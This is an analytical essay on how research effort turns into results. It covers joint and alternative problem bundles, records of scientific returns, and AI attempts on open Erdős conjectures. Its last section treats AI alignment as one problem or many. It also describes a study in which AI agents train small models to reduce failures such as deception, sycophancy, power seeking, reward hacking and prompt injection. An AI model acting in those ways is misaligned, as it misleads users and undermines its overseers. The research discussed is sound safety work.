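Suppose the same money pays for five large projects, each costing 20 units and worth 100, with the same chances of success. A funder who continues only if the first one succeeds has an expected profit of just 4 units and makes the right decision 60% of the time. The average return on each unit is the same as before, but the funder learns much less about the approach from one result than from 20.

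Correlated outcomes can make early results even more informative. In the field whose problems are all either eight times easier or eight times harder than expected, researchers who have spent 10 units on each problem will have solved about 48 in the easy case and about two in the hard case. They can then tell which case they are in and revise the poor forecasts they made before starting.

Heavy-tailed benefits are harder to estimate. Suppose again that one of 100 problems accounts for half the value, and a funder judges the field from the solutions to ten problems chosen at random. There is a 90% chance that the sample misses the big problem, which makes the average benefit look about half as large as it is. If the sample includes it, the average looks more than five times too large. Scherer and Harhoff therefore advise judging a technology programme by its relatively few big successes rather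 than its many failures.

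## What if every part must be solved, or any one part is enough?

Each problem in a cause like global health is worth solving on its own, but even a perfect rocket engine is no use without a guidance system. A goal that needs all of its parts, like a rocket, is a joint bundle. In an alternative bundle, any one part is enough. For example, several vaccine designs could each end an epidemic, and a second success would add little.

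How the parts combine can matter much more than how many there are. Suppose a goal has five parts, each with a difficulty between 1 and 10,000 units as in the standard example, and researchers put equal effort into each. They have an even chance of success after about 16 units in total if any one part is enough, but only after about 15,200 if they need all five. Doubling the number of parts to ten changes these totals much less, to about 19 and 54,000.

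Let r be the effort on each of the n parts, so that total effort R is nr. The chance of solving any given part is p = ln(r/x)/w. If the outcomes are independent:

chance of solving all n parts = pⁿ

chance of solving at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Total effort | Effort on each of five parts | Chance of solving a given part | Chance of solving all five | Chance of solving at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
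| 50 | 10 | 25% | 0.1% | 76% |
| 500 | 100 | 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 75% | 24% | 99.9% |
| 19,900 | 3,980 | 90% | 59% | over 99.9% |

In an additive bundle, each tenfold increase in effort from 5 units to 50,000 adds 25 percentage points. If the goal needs all five parts, the four increases add about 0.1, 3, 21 and 76 points. If any one part is enough, they add about 76, 21, 3 and 0.1 points.

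### When the goal needs every part

Kremer (1993) applies this idea to whole economies in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*. The title refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather made one type, the O-rings, malfunction. Another of Kremer's examples is a company with an excellent product and excellent accounts, which can still fail because of bad marketing.

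In a joint bundle, an extra unit of work on one part matters only if researchers also solve all the others. The chance of that is pⁿ⁻¹, and the extra unit has the usual 1/(wr) chance of solving its own part, so:

marginal chance for a joint bundle = pⁿ⁻¹ / (wr)

As r grows, the chance of solving the other parts rises while the usual marginal chance falls. Their product is proportional to ln(r/x)ⁿ⁻¹/r, and setting its derivative to zero gives ln(r/x) = n − 1. Marginal returns therefore increase until effort on each part reaches:

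r = x eⁿ⁻¹

That is about 55 times the lower bound for five parts and about 8,100 times for ten. In the standard example, the chance of success when marginal returns peak is 1.5% for a five-part goal and 79% for a ten-part goal. Marginal returns on the ten-part goal therefore increase through most of the programme, and with eleven or more parts they increase until the work is finished.

After the peak, marginal returns fall more slowly than the logarithmic rule implies. Doubling the units on each of five parts from 1,000 to 2,000 reduces the value of the next unit by 27%, compared with 50% under the rule.

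Someone who contributes early to a joint bundle should judge the contribution by the total effort they expect in the end. On their own, ten units of effort, two on each of the five parts, give about a 1 in 400,000 chance of success. But if total effort is going to reach 5,000 units anyway, ten units more or fewer change the chance of success by about 1 in 2,900, whether they come first or last.

### Working on one part at a time

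Equal effort on every part is wasteful if researchers can tell which parts they have solved. Suppose a team works on the five parts one at a time, moves on as soon as it solves one, and abandons the goal if any part is still unsolved after 1,000 units of work. This team has the same 24% chance of success as a team that spends 1,000 units on every part, but it uses about 1,090 units on average instead of 5,000. Most of the saving comes from stopping work on solved parts, and the rest comes from giving up after a failure.

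The order of the parts also affects the cost. If one part costs 10 units to attempt and fails half the time, while another costs 100 and fails one time in ten, starting with the cheap, risky part costs 60 units on average, compared with 109 for the reverse order.

Kremer considers a similar case in which workers can detect mistakes before anyone adds more work. For example, one of Rembrandt's assistants would prepare the canvas, another would paint most of a figure, and Rembrandt would paint the face and hands only if the result was acceptable. In Kremer's model, the most skilled workers take the last stages, because a mistake there destroys the most valuable inputs. For the same reason, a research team should investigate the most doubtful parts of a problem before spending much on the others.

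### When any one part is enough

In an alternative bundle, an extra unit on one approach matters only if all the others fail:

marginal chance for an alternative bundle = (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ / (wr)

Both factors get worse as effort grows, so returns diminish faster than logarithmically. With 100 units of effort on each of five approaches, the next unit is worth about a fiftieth as much as it was with 10 units on each, compared with a tenth as much under the logarithmic rule.

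Spreading effort across the approaches is much better than putting it all into one. Fifty units of effort divided among five approaches give a 76% chance of success, compared with 42% if they all go to one. But this assumes that starting an approach takes almost no effort. If each one needed 10 units of preparation, dividing 50 units among five would leave nothing for the work itself. It would then be best to try two or three, which would give about a 50% chance of success.

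Two of Cotton-Barratt's exceptions to the logarithmic rule are bundles in which one part has a known difficulty. One is the uncertain task with a 1,000-unit chore attached, which is a joint bundle because the project needs both. The other is the problem with a slow but certain method, which is an alternative bundle because either that method or a shortcut would solve it.

### When the parts share one difficulty

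The formulas assume that failure on one part gives no evidence about the others. This assumption is often wrong, because approaches to the same problem may all be held up by the same obstacle.

In the earlier example of a field that is either eight times easier or eight times harder than forecasters think, 10 units of work on one approach still have a 25% chance of success. If that approach fails, the field is more likely to be the hard kind, and 10 units on a second approach have an 18% chance. After four approaches fail, the fifth has only a 6% chance. The chance that at least one of the five works is 54%, compared with 76% if the approaches were independent.

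The same correlation makes a joint bundle more likely to succeed. With 1,000 units on each part, the chance of solving all five rises from 24% to 46%, because in an easy field the parts tend to be solved together. Correlation changes the expected benefit of joint and alternative bundles, whereas in an additive bundle it only makes the outcome less predictable.

Wu works out what a solver should do when every approach to a problem shares one unknown difficulty. In one of his examples, each approach has a 75% chance of being valid, and the problem has a 50% chance of being hard, which would halve the rate at which valid approaches produce breakthroughs. The best policy is to spend 1.06 units of effort on the first approach and then the same on a second. If neither has worked, the solver returns to the first and briefly splits effort between the two before trying a third.

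By the time both approaches have had their 1.06 units, the chance that the problem is hard has risen from 50% to 69%. This lowers the expected breakthrough rate of a new approach by about 13%. But the second failure also raises the first approach's chance of being valid from 41% to 43%, because a hard problem would explain why a valid approach hadn't worked yet.

Failure on one approach always lowers the expected breakthrough rate of the others. In this example, it barely changes the rate for the first approach, while a new approach has become noticeably less promising and still takes effort to devise. Returning to the first approach is therefore worthwhile.

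How long the solver should persist depends on what "hard" means. If hard problems are slow but possible, Wu finds that the solver should never stop devising new approaches. A long run of failures eventually suggests that all the existing approaches are flawed, and work on a flawed approach gives no evidence about the problem's difficulty. The solver's estimate of the difficulty then moves back towards its starting value, and devising a new approach seems worth the effort again. If hard problems are impossible, there is a maximum number of approaches worth trying.

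### When parts are only partly successful

A joint goal can keep some of its value when one part falls short. Kremer gives the example of "irregular" garments, which have slight imperfections and sell at half price. His formula multiplies the quality of every task:

value of the product = full value × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Each q is the share of the full value that the product is expected to keep after that task. A q of 0.95 can mean a 5% chance of ruining the product completely or a flaw that always reduces its value by 5%. The formula therefore covers both all-or-nothing parts and parts that partly succeed.

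If five parts are each 80% successful, the whole is worth only 33% of its full value. Small improvements to every part can therefore have large effects. Raising quality from 95% to 99% on each of ten tasks increases the product's value from 60% to 90% of its maximum. Kremer uses this to help explain how modest differences in skill could lead to very large differences in wages between countries.

Partial value matters much more for a joint bundle than for a single problem. Suppose each part's benefit builds up evenly with effort and the total benefit is the product of the five parts' benefits.

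| Effort on each part | Expected benefit, all-or-nothing parts | Expected benefit, even credit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 3% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 24% | 44% |

For a single problem at 100 units, giving even credit for partial progress reduced the value of the next unit by 1%. In the five-part bundle, it more than doubles that value, because work on one part is worth more when the others are likely to contribute something. Marginal returns still rise at first, but they peak at about 20 units on each part instead of 55. A funder should therefore account for partial value in a joint problem, even though they can often ignore it for a single one.

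Partly successful parts can be combined in other ways than by multiplying them. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985) gives a formula for a weakest-link good, in which the total is the smallest contribution. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian) illustrates this with a city wall that is only as good as its lowest point. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, its defence is a best-shot good, in which the total is the largest contribution.

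If five parts are each at 80%, the total is 80% under the weakest-link rule and 33% under the product rule. If four parts are at 80% and the fifth is at 20%, the product is 8.2%. Raising the weakest part by 10 percentage points adds 4.1 points to the product, while raising one of the others by 10 adds 1.0. Under the weakest-link rule, work on any of the stronger parts adds nothing.

Hirshleifer also describes cases between a simple sum and the weakest link, where contributions are ranked from smallest to largest and the larger ones get less weight. For contributions of 2, 4 and 8, the simple sum is 14, the weakest link is 2, and the total with weights of 1, ½ and ¼ is 6.

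### Counting the parts

The number of parts in a project depends partly on how someone describes it. In Kremer's example, a waiter's job can count as one task with a q of 0.97, or as three tasks (taking orders, serving and taking payment), each with a q of about 0.99. Both descriptions give the same result because 0.99³ is about 0.97.

Forecasters can easily underestimate a project's chances when they list the steps it needs. If they give the whole project a 50% chance, then split it into five independent steps and give each of those 50%, their forecast falls to 3% even though they have learned nothing new. To match their original forecast, they would have to give each step about 87%. The steep returns of a joint bundle are therefore convincing only with evidence, beyond a long list of steps, that the parts are separately difficult.

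### When different people pay for different parts

Hirshleifer and Varian are mainly interested in public goods, which benefit everyone regardless of who pays. People may be tempted to free ride and leave the cost to others.

With a weakest-link good, people gain little from free riding, since anyone who contributes less than the others lowers the total. But nobody gains by contributing more than the others either. Varian reports Hirshleifer's finding that this produces a range of stable outcomes, from everyone contributing nothing to everyone contributing as much as the least willing person wants. Varian shows that if people can see what others have already contributed, we should expect the highest of these outcomes.

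With a best-shot good, one contributor can do all the work while the others free ride. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, report experiments that strongly support these predictions. They found the least free riding for weakest-link goods and the most for best-shot goods.

Research funders face a similar coordination problem in a joint bundle, where every part must be solved. If four of five parts are sure to succeed, work on the fifth has the ordinary logarithmic returns of a single problem. If each of the other four has a 50% chance of success, the same work is worth a sixteenth as much. A funder who credibly promises to pay for one part therefore makes every other part a better investment.

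The best-shot result is less useful for research. According to Varian's summary of Hirshleifer, it is generally efficient if only those with the lowest costs contribute. That makes sense for city walls, where the builders know how high each wall will be. When nobody knows which approach will work, several people trying different approaches can do much better than one, as in the comparison of 76% with 42%.

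### What happens to the advice to favour neglected work

The usual advice to favour neglected problems depends on diminishing returns, so it can be badly wrong for joint bundles.

| Two equally valuable goals, compared by effort on each part | Value of the next unit on the more neglected goal, relative to the other |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic rule, 10 units against 100 | 10 times |
| Joint, five parts, 10 units against 100 | 0.6 times |
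| Joint, ten parts, 10 units against 100 | 0.02 times |
| Joint, five parts, 100 units against 1,000 | 2 times |
| Alternative, five parts, 10 units against 100 | 51 times |

A joint goal, where every part must be solved, can be too neglected for a little extra work to do much good. In an alternative bundle, where solving any one part is enough, neglect matters even more than the logarithmic rule implies.

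Neglect is also a very good guide to which part of a joint bundle to work on. Suppose four parts have received 1,000 units each and the fifth has received only 10. The next unit is worth 300 times as much on the fifth part as on any of the others, rather than the 100 times given by the logarithmic rule. A funder choosing between joint goals should therefore look for one that is well supported except for a single neglected part, even if the goal's total budget is large.

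Increasing returns also favour concentrating on one goal, at least for small budgets. Spending 100 units on one untouched five-part goal gives a 0.36% chance of achieving it, while splitting them equally between two such goals gives a combined expected benefit of 0.20% of one goal. With 5,000 units, both goals can get past the stage of increasing returns, and splitting gives an expected benefit of 28% of one goal, compared with 24% from spending everything on one.

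Small funders may need to coordinate before any of them contributes. If ten funders each give a little to a different joint goal, they may achieve almost nothing, even though pooling their money could have given one goal a reasonable chance of success. Each could pledge money on the condition that the others bring the total up to an agreed amount.

To decide on that amount, funders need to compare the expected benefit of the whole programme with the total effort it takes. If every part gets equal effort, the chance of success per unit is highest when each part gets r = x eⁿ units. For the five-part goal, that is about 740 units in total and gives a 4.7% chance of success, so the programme is worth funding only if the full benefit is worth more than about 15,700 units of effort. If the team instead works on one part at a time and gives up when a part is still unsolved after 1,000 units, it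 has a 24% chance of success and uses about 1,090 units on average, so a benefit worth about 4,600 units is enough. A goal worth 10,000 units would therefore be worth funding if funders are willing to stop, but not if they commit to equal spending on every part.

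## What do records of research fields and problem sets show?

Different kinds of bundle have very different returns curves, so a good record of effort and results could show which kind a real field resembles. Records of whole fields generally show diminishing returns, often close to logarithmic. But they rarely measure effort well, and the shape of the curve depends heavily on what people count as a result. They also don't show whether partial progress on an individual problem had any value before someone solved it.

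### Steady discoveries and growing budgets

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed a law of logarithmic returns for science in his 1978 book *Scientific Progress*. Cotton-Barratt explains that Rescher inferred the law from history, because first-rate discoveries seemed to arrive at a steady rate while the resources going into science grew exponentially.

Exponentially growing effort doubles at regular intervals, so under the logarithmic rule it produces steady progress. With other curves, progress speeds up. If total effort grows by 5% a year for 30 years, the number of discoveries per year rises 4.3-fold with linear returns, rises 2.1-fold if returns follow the square root of effort, and stays the same with logarithmic returns.

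Steady progress could have another cause, though. Some research takes time that money can't shorten, and a field limited in this way would also produce discoveries at a constant rate while its budget grew. The two explanations lead to different outcomes once the budget stops growing. Goudge (1981), in *Peirce and Rescher on Scientific Progress and Economy of Research*, reports Rescher's view that scientific progress would then keep slowing. If the budget levels off after a long period of 5% growth, when total effort to date is about twenty times the annual budget, the logarithmic rule implies that progress will fall to half its former pace after 20 years and a quarter after 60, whereas the pace won't change if time is the constraint.

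Rescher's inference also depends on which discoveries count as first-rate. A historian who lists the ten best discoveries of every decade will find steady progress even if progress was uneven. Rescher's theory centers on the distinction between important and routine results. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher*, his law is that knowledge grows only as the logarithm of the available information.

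Cotton-Barratt derived his law from assumptions about the difficulty of problems, and learned of Rescher's work only when he searched for evidence. The agreement between his law and Rescher's data is therefore slightly better evidence than it would be if he had designed his theory to fit them. Rescher's explanation was that the limits of scientific instruments made further progress expensive, which Cotton-Barratt considers plausible only in fairly restricted areas.

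### Drugs, crops and transistors

Cotton-Barratt adds that the number of new drugs approved in the United States each year has stayed roughly constant, even though spending on research has grown exponentially. He warns that companies finding the easy drugs first may not fully explain this. Stricter safety requirements, for example, would make each approval more expensive even if good compounds were as easy to find as ever.

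Crop research shows a similar pattern. Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) presents economists' data in which research effort rose 6- to 24-fold, depending on the measure. Soybean yields kept growing at about 1% a year, while corn yields grew at about 3% a year, a rate that appeared to be falling.

Yields that grow by a constant percentage grow by a larger amount each year. At 1% a year, they rise by 10.5% of their original level in the first decade and by 14.1% of it in the fourth. Returns to crop research could therefore be logarithmic if we measure benefits in percentages, but they are somewhat better than logarithmic if we measure them in tonnes.

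The choice matters much more for computer chips. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, it rises 32-fold in a decade. The percentage growth is the same in the second decade as in the first, but the second decade adds 32 times as many transistors.

For this reason, Cotton-Barratt thinks that chips and drugs may be examples of the same process, although people usually see accelerating progress in chips and decline in drugs. If each breakthrough in chip-making cuts costs by a fixed percentage, a steady supply of breakthroughs makes chips exponentially cheaper, while a steady supply of new drugs only lengthens the list of drugs at a constant rate. A funder therefore has to decide what counts as a unit of benefit before asking whether returns are logarithmic.

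Cotton-Barratt also shows how to use a record like this to estimate the value of more research. Suppose spending on medical research grows by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months per decade. Each 3% increase in total effort then adds about 0.6 months, so a doubling would add about 14 months. This calculation assumes that returns are logarithmic and attributes the whole improvement to research, so it isn't evidence for either assumption.

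### Young fields and mature ones

In *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, Wagner-Döbler (2001) tested Rescher's law on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics. He measured effort by the number of people working in each discipline and returns by the number of first-rate contributors. In both fields, the results fit logarithmic returns except in the early phases, when returns seemed closer to the square root of effort.

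The square-root phase doesn't necessarily contradict Cotton-Barratt's theory of fields, in which returns start out nearly linear and later become logarithmic. In the earlier example with 100 problems in every factor of ten, researchers who start with the easiest problems solve 30 with 43 units of effort and 120 with 650 units. Fifteen times the effort gives four times as many solutions, almost exactly as a square-root law predicts. Another fifteenfold increase only about doubles the total, to 235. Someone studying this field could easily describe its first stage as a square-root law and its later stage as logarithmic, even though both are parts of the same curve.

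Another explanation is that the harder problems in young fields are more valuable, which can also produce square-root returns. The number of first-rate contributors isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

Other results in Wagner-Döbler's paper weaken its support for Rescher. The relationship between effort and first-rate contributors fluctuated strongly, which he takes as a sign that science progresses in cycles. The data for nineteenth-century mathematics support logarithmic returns if we count outstanding people, but he found constant or even increasing returns when he looked at new formulas, theorems and axioms.

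Cotton-Barratt is unsure how well the number of first-rate contributors measures progress. One person may make a single important discovery or dozens, and a field that already has many famous names may offer less room for new ones.

### How long conjectures stay open

A list of separate problems avoids some of these difficulties, because we can usually say when someone posed a problem and when someone solved it. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes AI Impacts' list of conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, compiled in 2014 and updated in 2020.

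Many of the conjectures were still open, so their full lifetimes were unknown. AI Impacts accounted for this with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard statistical method that treats an open conjecture's current age as the minimum for its lifetime. The results closely fit an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years. On this curve, an open conjecture has about a 0.6% chance of being settled in any given year, whatever its age, and about one conjecture in eight would last at least as long as Fermat's last theorem.

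What this implies about returns depends on how much work mathematicians did each year. There are at least two ways to get a constant annual chance of success:

- **Effort grew exponentially.** If total effort on each conjecture grew by 3% a year, each doubling of effort would settle about 13% of the conjectures still open. This is the Pareto version of Cotton-Barratt's model, with α at about 0.2.
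- **Effort stayed level.** Each unit of work on an open conjecture would then have the same chance of success as the one before. We would expect this if breakthroughs were random and everyone already knew how hard the conjectures were.

The number of mathematicians has grown greatly, which favours the first explanation. But effort on one conjecture always starts from zero and can rise and fall with fashion, so it needn't grow the way mathematics as a whole does.

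The list also leaves out most of the easy problems. A question that someone answers within a month rarely becomes a named conjecture with a mention on Wikipedia, yet a log-uniform forecast implies many such questions. Bergal notes that especially hard conjectures may be more famous, which would make the estimated half-life too long. She adds that people may be more likely to remember old conjectures if someone solved them, which would make it too short.

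### Repeated attempts at the same problems

Researchers can measure effort much more precisely with AI systems, because they can give a system the same problem thousands of times. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied language models that make many independent attempts at each problem in a set, counting a problem as solved if any attempt is correct.

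If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of failing all k attempts is 0.9ᵏ. This falls exponentially and is almost zero after 100 attempts. But earlier work had found that the average failure rate across a set of problems falls much more slowly. It follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in attempts divides the failure rate by roughly the same number.

Both can be true if the problems differ enough in difficulty. Suppose a model has a 10% chance per attempt on half of the problems, a 1% chance on a quarter of them, a 0.1% chance on an eighth, and so on. The table compares this set with one that has equal numbers of problems at 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%.

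| Attempts at each problem | Chance of failure on a 10% problem | Chance of failure on a 1% problem | Share unsolved, each harder level half as common | Share unsolved, four equally common levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 65% | 81% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 33% | 57% |
| 1,000 | almost 0% | 0.004% | 16% | 32% |
| 10,000 | almost 0% | almost 0% | 8% | 9% |

The model soon solves nearly all the easy problems, so they stop affecting the average. After 1,000 attempts, most of the unsolved problems are those with a 0.1% chance or less of being solved per attempt. In the set where each harder level is half as common, some harder problems always remain, so the unsolved share halves with each tenfold increase in attempts.

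The set with four equally common difficulty levels is a rough version of log-uniform difficulty. Its returns are close to logarithmic, with each tenfold increase in attempts solving about another quarter of the problems. This can't continue, because no problem in the set has less than a 0.01% chance of being solved per attempt. Another tenfold increase, to 100,000 attempts, would leave only about 0.001% of the problems unsolved.

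Schaeffer and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let p be the chance of solving a problem in one attempt. If the share of problems with a chance below p is proportional to pᵇ when p is small, then the average failure rate after k attempts falls as 1/kᵇ when k is large. Under mild conditions, a power law in the average failure rate also implies this distribution of difficulties. In the example where each harder level is half as common, b is about 0.3.

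A test of the explanation used data from the Pythia family of language models on 128 mathematics problems. Failures on each problem fell exponentially, as expected, while the average across problems followed a power law. The distribution of single-attempt success rates also had the long tail of very hard problems that the explanation requires.

This is good evidence that a smooth total can come from many problems that each behave quite differently, but weaker evidence about how difficulty varies in real research. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that test designers deliberately include problems of varying difficulty, and that researchers may pay more attention to results that form a neat power law. The attempts were also independent, so the model did not learn from its failures as human researchers usually do.

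A model's success rate is hardest to measure on the hardest problems. If a model fails on a problem 10,000 times, its chance of success on each attempt could be one in 20,000 or zero. Further attempts could solve the problem in the first case but not in the second.

### Sixty-eight open problems

Tests made from solved problems can't show how much effort it takes to discover something new. In September 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI therefore released 68 conjectures that were all unsolved the month before. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that they come from a catalogue of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the catalogue, chose the ones he thought most interesting and difficult. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof.

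Each system had one attempt at each conjecture, limited to $300 of computing or 72 hours of work. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and four other models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, and it solved three more. The table combines these attempts with the original run but leaves out seven unsolved conjectures on which Astra completed only one attempt.

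| Problem number | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

The problems differ in difficulty. Across the attempts in the table, the success rate was about 7%, but all six attempts at problem 74 succeeded. If every problem had been equally hard, the chance of that would have been about one in seven million.

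Luck also matters. The most expensive solution to problem 74 cost nearly six times as much as the cheapest, so there is no fixed threshold of effort even for one model on one problem. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom think the six solutions contain three distinct arguments, though they had examined the solutions only briefly.

Epoch AI says that the original run cost roughly $20,000 and that all the attempts together cost over $220,000. Most of the larger sum was spent on failed attempts. The 14 successful attempts in the table cost about $4,600 in total, or 2% of the larger sum, but nobody knew in advance which attempts would succeed.

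The $20,000 appears to be the budget of $300 for each of 68 problems rather than the amount spent. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so their software used an older model's prices, which were about half as high. Failed attempts cost $545 to $572 each, which puts the whole run at about $37,000. Astra also solved problem 1 for $405, but that solution doesn't count towards its score because it went over the $300 limit. So the run produced either two solutions for about $20,000 or three for about $37,000.

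These figures suggest diminishing returns. The first $20,000 produced two solutions, at $10,000 each, and the next $200,000 produced three more, at about $67,000 each. But many different curves pass through these two points, and their forecasts for ten times as much spending differ widely.

| Type of curve | Solutions for $2.2 million, starting from two for $20,000 | Solutions for $2.2 million, starting from three for $37,000 |
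|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 8 | 8 |
| Power law | 12 | 10 |
| Linear | 35 | 27 |

The two points also come from different experiments. In the additional attempts, Epoch AI varied the budgets, the setup and the number of attempts at each problem. Making more attempts may have different returns from making longer ones, and the two are mixed together here.

The small number of solutions is another difficulty. If similar sets of 68 problems contained an average of two that Astra could solve for $300, about one set in seven would contain none and another one in seven would contain four or more. Also, seven of the conjectures concern the same kind of object, a Sidon set. Adamczewski and Bloom say a single insight could settle all seven, although this would surprise them.

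By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's tracking page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. Extending the earlier curve with these solutions would require a comparable figure for what OpenAI spent. A better model can also make the number of solutions jump even if spending stays the same.

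### Why counts can't identify the right model

The number of solved problems is a poor measure of their value. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier experiment in which an AI system settled nine of 353 statements based on Erdős's problems, or 2.5%. GPT-6 Astra scored 2.9% on the newer set. The percentages are similar, but the two sets of solutions could differ greatly in value, because nobody had selected the 353 statements for their importance and many of the Erdős problems that AI had solved before were obscure.

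Counting also treats every problem as all-or-nothing. In Epoch AI's test, a system gets no credit for showing that a conjecture would imply a famous unsolved one, though mathematicians might think this leaves almost nothing more to say about the conjecture. A system may also get no credit for a correct argument because it can't write it in Lean. For another of Erdős's problems, which an OpenAI model settled, the ordinary proof took 18 pages and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

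Measuring total benefit instead of counting solutions might still not show whether partial work has value. In the earlier example of 100 equally valuable problems, raising effort on each from 100 units to 1,000 adds 25 percentage points if the problems are all-or-nothing and 24 if their benefits build up evenly. No measure of scientific progress is accurate enough to detect that difference.

The level of benefit differs more, but using that difference requires knowing the full value of solving everything in the field. Nobody knows this while most of the field is unsolved.

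Records of abandoned projects would be more informative. If a team stops work on a problem and others later use its results, the problem wasn't all-or-nothing. These records are likely to be incomplete, because people publish successes more often than failures. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao making this complaint about AI research in mathematics, where companies have announced solutions without saying how many problems they tried.

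## Is AI alignment one problem or many?

AI alignment is the task of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers or users intend. Researchers disagree about whether it is one hard problem, a list of separate problems, or a set of requirements that developers must meet all at once. Each view implies a different returns curve, so which view is right affects how much another year of research is worth and what researchers should work on.

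In experiments, researchers have reduced many known alignment failures by degrees, including ten at once in the same model. This fits the view that alignment is many problems. But people who think alignment has a single hard problem at its core would expect these results too, because they worry about systems far more capable than any in the experiments.

### How people describe the task

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, is the best-known source of the hard-core view. Nate Soares, then its executive director, argued in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022) that most research programmes avoid the central difficulty. He expects an AI system's abilities to start generalising very well to new situations at some point, while the good behaviour its developers trained into it won't. Yudkowsky adds in *AGI Ruin: A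 List of Lethalities* (2022) that developers must succeed on their first attempt with a system that could kill everyone, because a failure would leave nobody alive to try again. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, has said that the organisation doesn't see a promising "angle of attack on the core problem".

If they are right, alignment is close to a single all-or-nothing problem, but total effort, R, should exclude work that doesn't address the core of the problem. If only a twentieth of past work addressed the core, an extra unit of core work is worth twenty times what the logarithmic rule gives for the field as a whole, and an extra unit of other work is worth almost nothing. If nobody knows how to approach the core, effort may also still be below x, the level at which a solution first becomes plausible.

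*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, instead divides accident risk into five practical research problems. One is avoiding harmful side effects, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase. Another is reward hacking, in which a system exploits a flaw in how people measure its success. A robot that stops breaking vases is an improvement even if it still games its reward. If all the harms are separate like this, alignment is an additive bundle, and its returns depend mainly on how much the problems differ in difficulty.

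Joe Carlsmith's essay *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2024) defines solving the problem as having avoided a bad form of AI takeover, built the dangerous kind of superintelligent agent, gained access to the main benefits of superintelligence, and become able to get a significant part of those benefits from such agents. All four conditions must hold, so avoiding takeover by never building the agents would not count as a solution, though it might be a good outcome.

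Carlsmith's conditions define success and aren't meant to divide up the research. But if each condition needs separate work, alignment is a joint bundle, meaning that the parts pay off only when all of them are solved, and early work has increasing returns. Alignment also has an uncertain deadline, because the work has to be ready before someone builds the dangerous agents.

On the most hopeful reading, any one of several approaches could be enough to solve alignment. Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) judges each proposal by four tests: whether its training objective is the right one, whether the trained system adopts that objective, and whether the method can compete with less careful ones on training cost and on performance. Each proposal is a joint bundle because it has to pass all four tests, while the eleven together are an alternative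 bundle because one success could be enough.

Suppose every proposal has an independent 50% chance of passing each test. A single proposal has only a 6% chance of passing all four, but there is a 51% chance that at least one of the eleven does. Now suppose whether systems adopt their training objective depends on one obstacle that all eleven proposals share. If the chance of overcoming it is 50%, the chance that at least one proposal passes all four tests falls to 38%. If the chance of overcoming it is 2%, no number of proposals could raise the overall chance above 2%. People can therefore agree that there are many approaches to alignment and still think that they all depend on solving the same hard problem.

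In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the AI developer Anthropic describes three scenarios for how difficult alignment could be, without committing to one. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, the problem is essentially unsolvable, and nobody should build very advanced AI.

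Anthropic plans for all three scenarios because it doesn't know which is true. In the pessimistic scenario, safety research would still be useful if it produced evidence strong enough to persuade developers to stop. The simple all-or-nothing model omits this benefit because it assigns no value to learning that a problem has no solution.

### Ten failures, one at a time

The additive reading is the easiest to test, because researchers can already measure many alignment failures. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten of them. The paper first appeared in August 2026 under a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

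The ten failures include deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), power seeking, reward hacking and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the material a model is processing). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to try to improve a small open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. In each attempt, an agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and received a score. The agents could see one another's results.

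A method couldn't use the test data or train the model on answers from a stronger model. It also didn't count if it made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

The score for each test is the share of the gap to perfect performance that the method closes:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

If a model goes from 40% to 70% on a test, the method has closed half the gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each test, which is the nth root of the product of n shares. This treats the tests for one failure as a joint bundle with partial credit. If a method closes 80% of the gap on three tests and 20% on a fourth, its score is 57%. As with Kremer's product formula, the weakest test is the most valuable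 one to improve, and if it shows no improvement, the score is zero.

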